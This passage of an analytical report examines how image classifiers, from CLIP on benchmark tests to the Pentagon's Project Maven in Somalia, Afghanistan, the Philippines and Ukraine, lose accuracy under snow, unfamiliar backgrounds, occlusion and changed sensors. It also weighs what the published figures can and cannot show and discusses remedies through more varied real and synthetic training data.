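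Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attributed even less to the background. They used heat maps to find which part of each misclassified image had led CLIP to its wrong answer. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in the easy group and 46.6% in the hard group, and the background accounted for 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. Errors due to the background therefore affected about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in the two groups, which explains 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals.

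This probably underestimates the role of the background. Snow might ordinarily lead CLIP to choose "polar bear" over "brown bear". On grass, without that cue, CLIP may choose the wrong bear even though the heat map still highlights the animal. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to put objects from 33 classes into 20 new settings, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. But some of that drop may come from the editing itself, which lowered accuracy considerably in Xiao and colleagues' control with matching backgrounds.

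Larger CLIP models generally lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal, as did models trained on carefully filtered images. More data alone hardly helped. For the ViT-B/16 design, increasing the training set from 400 million to 2 billion images of similar quality reduced the drop only from 20.9 points to 20.0. Wang and colleagues also proved that a simplified linear version of CLIP learns to match captions with backgrounds when the two are strongly correlated. In a test with artificially coloured backgrounds, naming the colour in the captions did not prevent this.

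### Military vehicles behind grey dots

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested CLIP models on 18 types of vehicle, including the T-72, Leopard 2 and M1A2 tanks, in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025). They collected about 50 public photographs of each type and used 16 for training, 4 for validation and the rest for testing.

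Their "snow" consists of grey dots, one to three pixels across, scattered over the image. The dots cover an exact share of the picture, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. Like the flakes in ImageNet-C, they lie in front of an otherwise unchanged scene, so the test measures the effect of partial concealment by fine particles, not the effect of winter conditions as a whole.

The score is the average accuracy over all levels of cover, divided by the accuracy A₀ on clean images:

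score = (1/A₀) × (1/20) Σ (A_i + A_{i+1})/2

The sum runs over the 20 steps. Because of the division, the score measures how much of its accuracy a model keeps rather than how accurate it is. A classifier whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to zero scores 50%, while one whose accuracy stays at 40% throughout scores 100%, although both average 40%.

Van Woerden and colleagues compared the zero-shot version of one model, CLIPA-ViT-L/14, with two versions trained on the vehicle photographs. For one they trained only a new final layer, and for the other they fine-tuned the whole network. Multiplying each score by the clean accuracy gives the average accuracy in the last column:

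| Training | Clean accuracy | Snow score | Average accuracy over all snow levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives 88.0% for the clean accuracy of the final-layer version, but its results table and main text give 84.0%.

The final-layer version's score fell by a third, yet its average accuracy under the dots was the same as the zero-shot model's. It did better on clean images and worse on heavily covered ones. With 30% of the picture covered, it was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the zero-shot model. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each test once, on roughly 540 images, so the six-point difference could be due to chance. The fully fine-tuned version was at least about as accurate as the zero-shot model at every level. It was the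 best of the three for a user who cares about correct answers, even though its score was lower than the zero-shot model's.

Because the training photographs were clean, training the new final layer on them did not favor features that the dots leave intact. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), training a new final layer on ImageNet had similarly lowered CLIP's effective robustness by a significant amount. Both results are consistent with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who retrained the last layer on images that broke the link between bird and background. The comparable remedy here would be to include partly covered vehicles in the training set, and van Woerden and colleagues recommend training with realistic obstructions.

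The pattern of the cover mattered as much as the amount. For a larger model, PE-Core-ViT-L/14, 80% cover lowered accuracy by 21.6 points with vertical bars and by 60.2 points with rain streaks. Bars leave whole pieces of a vehicle visible, while streaks and dots disturb every part of it. Network design also mattered. Two CLIP models had the same clean accuracy, 34.8%, but the transformer scored 60.0% in snow and the convolutional network 38.2%. Van Woerden and colleagues think a transformer does better because it relates distant parts of the image from the start, while a convolutional network first combines neighbouring pixels, which the dots corrupt.

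The largest model, PE-Core-ViT-G/14, reached 88.5% accuracy on clean images and a snow score of 71.4% without training on the vehicle photographs. Its average accuracy under the dots was therefore 63%, well above the smaller model's accuracy after full fine-tuning. No people took the test, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors are due to lost information.

### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

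Newer multimodal models combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about a picture. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal. Both had smaller drops in accuracy than most CLIP models but were much less accurate. Those two models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

More recent tests still find that the scene can mislead models. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, asked 40 open models questions of the form "is there a [object]?" They digitally erased an object, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated object that was also missing from the edited picture. They measured a model's reliance on the scene as the difference between the two error rates. Any damage from the editing affects both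 questions, so it should largely cancel out.

A model's predicted error in a new setting is its ordinary error plus its reliance multiplied by the share of misleading questions. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 40 points, and model B has 10% and 10 points. If 5% of the questions are misleading, the predicted errors are 7% for A and 10.5% for B. If half are misleading, they are 25% and 15%, so B becomes the better choice. In practice, someone has to label 650 to 1,200 images from the new setting to calibrate the program that estimates the share of misleading questions.

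On two new collections in which 80% of the questions were misleading, the average error was 30.4% when models were chosen by their ordinary error and 18.8% when they were chosen by the prediction. Choosing by the prediction did not help on a third collection, contrary to what Mohammad and Younis had predicted. An error of 18.8% is still nearly one wrong answer in five, on questions selected to be difficult. A snowfield with track marks and army trucks but no tanks would be a similar test for a model looking for tanks.

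*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested multimodal models on driving scenes in real fog, rain, snow and low light, with more than 13,000 questions about camera, lidar and radar data. The models consistently did worse in these conditions. Fine-tuning a model on normal weather and then training it by reinforcement learning in bad weather made it more robust. In *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026), models also did substantially worse in bad weather at outlining the object that a question referred to.

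These results show that bad weather still causes errors in multimodal models, but not how many errors the strongest models of late 2026 make. Mohammad and Younis compared only open models, and ran half of the 30 in their main pool in compressed form. There appear to be no published figures for the leading commercial models on snowy ground or unusual backgrounds. According to *RemoteShield* (2026), researchers have also rarely tested multimodal models for satellite and aerial images under realistic combinations of degraded pictures and varied wording.

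## Military target recognition in desert, jungle and snow, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven is the best-documented real counterpart of the tank legend. The US Defense Department launched it in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted software to pick out people, vehicles and other objects. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps ran the project until late 2021. According to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, one of his colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage in order to win approval. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The project later trained models on satellite images too.

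Most of what the public knows about Maven's accuracy comes from one journalist, Katrina Manson, who wrote a feature for Bloomberg in February 2024 and the book *Project Maven* in 2026. Kraus praises the book's neutrality but says military sources may sometimes have given her a curated view. Such a view would probably have made the project look better than it was, so there is little reason to doubt the poor results she reports.

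*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the Maven programme as a whole, which includes the object-detection models, from Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by the software company Palantir. The platform displays the models' detections alongside many other kinds of data, and people check the labels there. The accuracy figures are for the detection models, so they don't measure how often people make wrong decisions with the platform.

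### Early errors in Somalia and Afghanistan

The first models went to Somalia in 2017. The book *Project Maven* describes them as erratic, according to The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). They labelled clouds as flying school buses, and the next year, in Afghanistan, they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the labels also flickered. The model processed each video frame separately, so it could recognise an object in one frame and miss it in the next. The analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the model.

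The model mistook clouds, trees and rocks for targets, perhaps because its training images contained too few of them labelled as background for it to learn to ignore them. The car detector that Torralba and Efros tested on unfamiliar scenery apparently made the same kind of mistake.

During one raid, however, a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view, and Maven detected him in less than a second when the team ran it on the same video. The comparison is fair because both used the same footage, but it covers only one clip, apparently chosen because the analyst had been slow. The detection in the bushes is also hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at this stage, and a model that produces many false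 alarms will sometimes mark a hidden person by chance.

### What 84%, 60% and 30% could mean

Bloomberg's 2024 feature reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that helped develop Maven Smart System, correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a later summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, applies the first two figures to "objects" instead of tanks. It leaves out the snow figure but adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments.

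The percentages could be recall, the share of real tanks that the model finds, or precision, the share of its "tank" labels that are right. Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. If all of these were false tanks, a precision of 60% would require fifteen correctly detected tanks in every square kilometre, which is implausible over any large area. The 60% is therefore more likely to be recall, or a score on pictures that someone had already selected.

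If the figure is recall, Maven would find 12 of 20 tanks spread over 100 square kilometres and add 1,000 false detections, so about one detection in 84 would be a real tank. In snow it would find six. This is only a rough illustration, because the false detections probably include other kinds of object and their number must vary with the terrain. The Philco-Ford engineers of the 1960s wanted no more than one false alarm in 100 frames, each covering 1,000 by 1,000 feet. Those frames add up to 9.3 square kilometres, where Maven's rate would give 93 false alarms.

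Any such test also needs someone who knows the right answers. In an exercise with practice vehicles, the organisers know where each one stands. For wartime images, the answers may have to come from other analysts. If those analysts were right 84% of the time, even a perfect model's answers would match theirs on only 84% of the images.

The most important missing figure is the soldiers' score in snow. If it also halved, to 42%, much of Maven's decline was probably due to information missing from the images. If it stayed near 84%, the images still contained enough information to recognise a tank, and Maven did not use it. Observers on the Kola Peninsula could find white-painted tanks on open snow at 500 metres, but they were looking from the ground, not at satellite images.

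Nor do the figures show that snow alone caused the decline, because the snowy pictures may have differed in other ways. Here is an invented example that reproduces Maven's scores:

| | Bare ground | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar types of tank recognised | 70% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar types recognised | 20% | 10% |
| Share of tanks that are of a familiar type | 80% | 40% |
| All tanks recognised | 60% | 30% |

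Snow lowers the score by only 10 points for either type of tank. The other 20 points of the drop come from the larger share of unfamiliar types in the snowy pictures. A different sensor or landscape could have the same effect.

Settling the matter would require comparing the scores with vehicle type, sensor and landscape held constant, but no Maven test set is public. A U.S. Department of Defense (2018) determination covers information including the project's data sets, relative weaknesses and performance metrics. According to Kraus, the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. The public study of military vehicles by van Woerden and colleagues can't replace this comparison because it simulated snow by scattering grey dots over ordinary photographs.

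### From dusty ground to jungle

Manson's book also reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines. According to *Point, click, destroy*, people in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

The colour of the ground alone is unlikely to have been a spurious cue, because Afghan footage shows dust whether or not anyone is in view. Contrast between people and the ground is a better candidate. If people in the training footage usually looked darker than the dust around them, a model could learn to search for dark shapes on a pale surface, which would fail in jungle. It is just as plausible that the footage included too few people among leaves for the model to learn what they look like there. Trees also hide people, and the drones, cameras, altitude and clothing may all have changed along with the background.

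How the team measured success could also matter. Suppose the 70% is precision, so that an hour of Afghan video produces 70 correct detections of people and 30 false ones. If people appear a fifth as often in the Philippine video, and the model finds the same share of them and raises as many false alarms, it would make 14 correct detections and 30 false ones, a precision of 32%. The model would be no worse at recognising people, and the whole fall would be due to label shift.

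A background swap, and a count of the people whom analysts could see in the Philippine video, would help to separate these causes.

### Ukraine in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe and began using Maven to look for Russian vehicles. At first it worked poorly. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson says the AI was not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The earlier models had been developed during wars against insurgents, who had few tanks, in places with little snow.

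The team gathered new satellite images and asked companies including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division to improve the models overnight. After retraining on images of the long column of Russian armour heading for Kyiv, the models began to find vehicles. This quick improvement suggests that the images had contained usable evidence all along, so lost information can't have been the whole problem.

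It is harder to say how much the retraining improved recognition in snow. Vehicles in one column share a road, a direction, the weather and often a type. If a model is trained on some of them and recognizes the others, it has passed something close to an ordinary held-out test, in which the test images resemble the training images. It could have learned that tanks come in lines on roads. Images of a vehicle standing alone at the edge of a snowy wood would be a better test.

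Kraus writes that by May, after solving some early technical problems, the corps was frequently sharing Maven's detections with Ukraine. The models had improved, more images had become available and the snow had melted, all within the same three months, so it is hard to separate their effects. A larger number of detections is also not a measure of accuracy. Bloomberg published its figure of under 30% in snow two years after the overnight retraining. Unless that figure came from old tests, the snow problem persisted after the retraining.

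The models also had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy*. This has nothing to do with season or light. A turret and gun are among the clearest signs of a tank, and training images collected in peacetime would contain few tanks without them. Whether a wreck should be labelled as a tank depends on whether the purpose is to count every tank in a picture or only find those that can still fight. A team that changed its mind about this would cause a concept shift.

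In 2021 and 2022, the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Many of the others may have been dropped because they were made for different objects or sensors. But to the extent that the team chose by test scores, those scores would have overstated the chosen algorithms' accuracy. Suppose each of 1,500 algorithms was right on half of all images and made its errors independently of the others. On a test of 100 images, the best 24 would average about 62% by luck, but only 50% on new images. A fair estimate of accuracy in Ukraine would have needed a second set of images that included snow.

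Weather continued to affect the models during exercises. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers who had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted. It still worked, but they consulted the developers, who improved it for different conditions. Probasco presents this as a success of the corps's 90-day cycle of development and testing. Soldiers who use a model every day can notice a decline that no held-out test would reveal, although they notice false alarms more easily than missed objects. But 90 days is about the length of a season, so a full cycle that began at the first snowfall would finish at the end of winter. This may be why the team in 2022 had to work overnight.

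General Cogbill of the corps gave the system a "C" at a conference in August 2024 and said officials would welcome anything that performed better, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

### The Air Force's missile test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a failure that involved a change of viewpoint instead of weather. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental algorithm performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time.

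The algorithm's confidence in its answers on the new data was 90%, about 65 points above its accuracy of 25%. A user who trusted the confidence scores would have had no warning of the errors, which Simpson found more worrying than the low accuracy itself. People often misread the two numbers in the headline as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%, but Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions.

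He blamed the training data, and a gap in its coverage is the obvious explanation, since a missile seen from above has a different outline from one seen at a slant. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The Air Force described results for only two of the eight possible combinations, so those results can't show which change was responsible. Testing the old sensor from the new angle, or the new sensor with a single missile, would have begun to separate the causes.

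The number of missiles may also have affected the scoring. Suppose an answer counted as right only if the algorithm identified every missile in the scene. If it recognised each missile 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a scene with four missiles right only 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Simpson did not explain the scoring, so the algorithm's ability to recognise a missile could have fallen much less than 25% suggests.

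### Collecting images for new conditions

A former Pentagon official who had supported Maven told CSIS that the project had a labelled dataset suited to deserts under clear skies and a high sun, and that a model trained on it performed worse in a snowy landscape. Latent AI's *AI Under Fire* quotes the remark. The company has an interest in the problem because it sells tools for adapting models in the field, but the official's account agrees with Manson's reporting. If the main cause is gaps in the training data, the remedy is more varied images.

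In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models, argues that computer vision is mature and that the main barriers to its use are institutional. Security classification rules keep developers from getting the images they need for retraining, and approval processes prevent a model from being updated while conditions change. She also warns that models trained on a fixed dataset can quickly go out of date as opponents modify or camouflage their equipment.

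Pierson's argument fits the coverage gaps well but the accuracy figures less well. The images that would fill the gaps may already exist but be secret. However, a technology that finds fewer than a third of tanks in snow is mature only for the conditions it was trained on. Pierson could answer that continuous retraining is part of the technology, but retraining can't reveal vehicles hidden by snow or trees, and results would still be poor at first in each new setting.

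The number of images needed grows quickly as conditions multiply. According to Manson's book, the training set for a single algorithm is perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. Four seasons, three kinds of terrain, two sensors and two viewing angles make 48 combinations. Divided evenly, 10,000 images would leave about 208 for each combination, including images without a target. A model doesn't need examples of every combination if it can apply what it learns about snow on one kind of terrain to another, but the failures in Ukraine and the Philippines are a reason to test that ability before relying on it.

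Images of an opponent's equipment are also harder to get than images of pedestrians and streetlights. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* points out that training data must closely resemble the conditions of use. Satellites have an advantage because they can photograph foreign forces in peacetime. *Point, click, destroy* describes how the Maven team discovered that the Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after each mission, erasing maritime data the team wanted. After some resistance the Navy supplied the data, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, ports and buoys.

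Later models trained on a large collection of ship images could sometimes recognise particular types of vessel. But Manson told Hendrix that spray on a camera lens could make a model lose track of a ship. Spray removes information from the image, at least until the lens clears.

### Ukrainian footage

The war in Ukraine has produced the largest known collection of battlefield video. In an interview with International Policy Digest, the analyst Samuel Bendett cites a public Ukrainian statement from December 2024 that systems had collected about two million hours (228 years) of video from frontline drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the Ukrainian government was combining material from many incompatible systems into "one universal military dataset". Some of the material came from military drones, and volunteers found much of the rest on social media.

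In 2026 Ukraine began letting eligible allies train models on its data, as Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* describes. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* quotes a Ukrainian specialist who says the dataset has labelled images of vehicles, drones, infantry and other objects from actual missions. The American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of labelled Ukrainian drone footage to its library, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*.

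Footage from several years of war should include several winters, as well as damaged and modified vehicles, so it could fill some of the gaps that hurt Maven in 2022. But a model can learn less from the footage than its length suggests. Two million hours at 30 frames a second is about 216 billion frames, while UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* puts the number of labelled frames in the shared dataset in the "millions". Even ten million would be fewer than one in 20,000 of the frames in the larger collection. Neighbouring frames are also almost identical, so a minute of video of one tank in one field adds little more variety than a few still pictures.

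Bendett says nothing is more varied than this footage. It may well be the most varied record of combat, but it comes from one region, and a model can't learn from it what people look like in a Philippine jungle. Much of it also comes from low-flying drones, which film vehicles from different angles and in finer detail than satellites do.

The choice of what to film and label could introduce a spurious cue. The footage that UNITED24 Media describes shows attacks on soldiers and vehicles. If developers trained a classifier mainly on such clips, nearly every snowy scene in the training data would contain a target, creating the same risk of false alarms as in Xu and Goel's blizzard photographs. Pierson says that images without the target often matter as much as images with it. Uneventful reconnaissance video could supply images without targets if someone labels it.

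Ukrainian developers often train small models on small datasets, partly so that they can retrain them quickly as conditions change, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A small model may cover only one season or region, but its users can replace it when the season ends, provided they notice the change in time. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* notes that people still have to modify and train the models for new or complex environments.

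### Synthetic images

Developers increasingly make artificial pictures where real ones are scarce. Defense One describes synthetic training data for military use as pictures or video that developers generate from real data to teach an algorithm to recognise real objects. A developer could show one vehicle from many angles, in many kinds of light, and on snow, grass and sand in equal numbers. That would fill a gap in the training data and remove the correlation between background and label.

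Synthetic images could also introduce a new misleading cue. If every snowy tank in the training set is synthetic and every empty snowfield is a real photograph, any trace of the generating software, such as edges that are slightly too clean, would predict the label "tank" perfectly. A model that relied on those traces could score well on a held-out test with the same mixture and still miss every real tank in snow. Developers can prevent this by generating empty snowfields with the same software, and can check for it by testing on real winter images kept out of training.

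No one appears to have published measurements of how much synthetic images or Ukrainian footage have improved Maven or any similar system in snow. In the civilian experiments, which are the nearest evidence, a little real footage from milder weather helped the detectors at the Danish harbour considerably, while Xu and Goel's artificial images of cars in winter mostly replaced missed cars with false alarms. Maven already raises many false alarms, so adding more could cancel much of the benefit of finding more targets.
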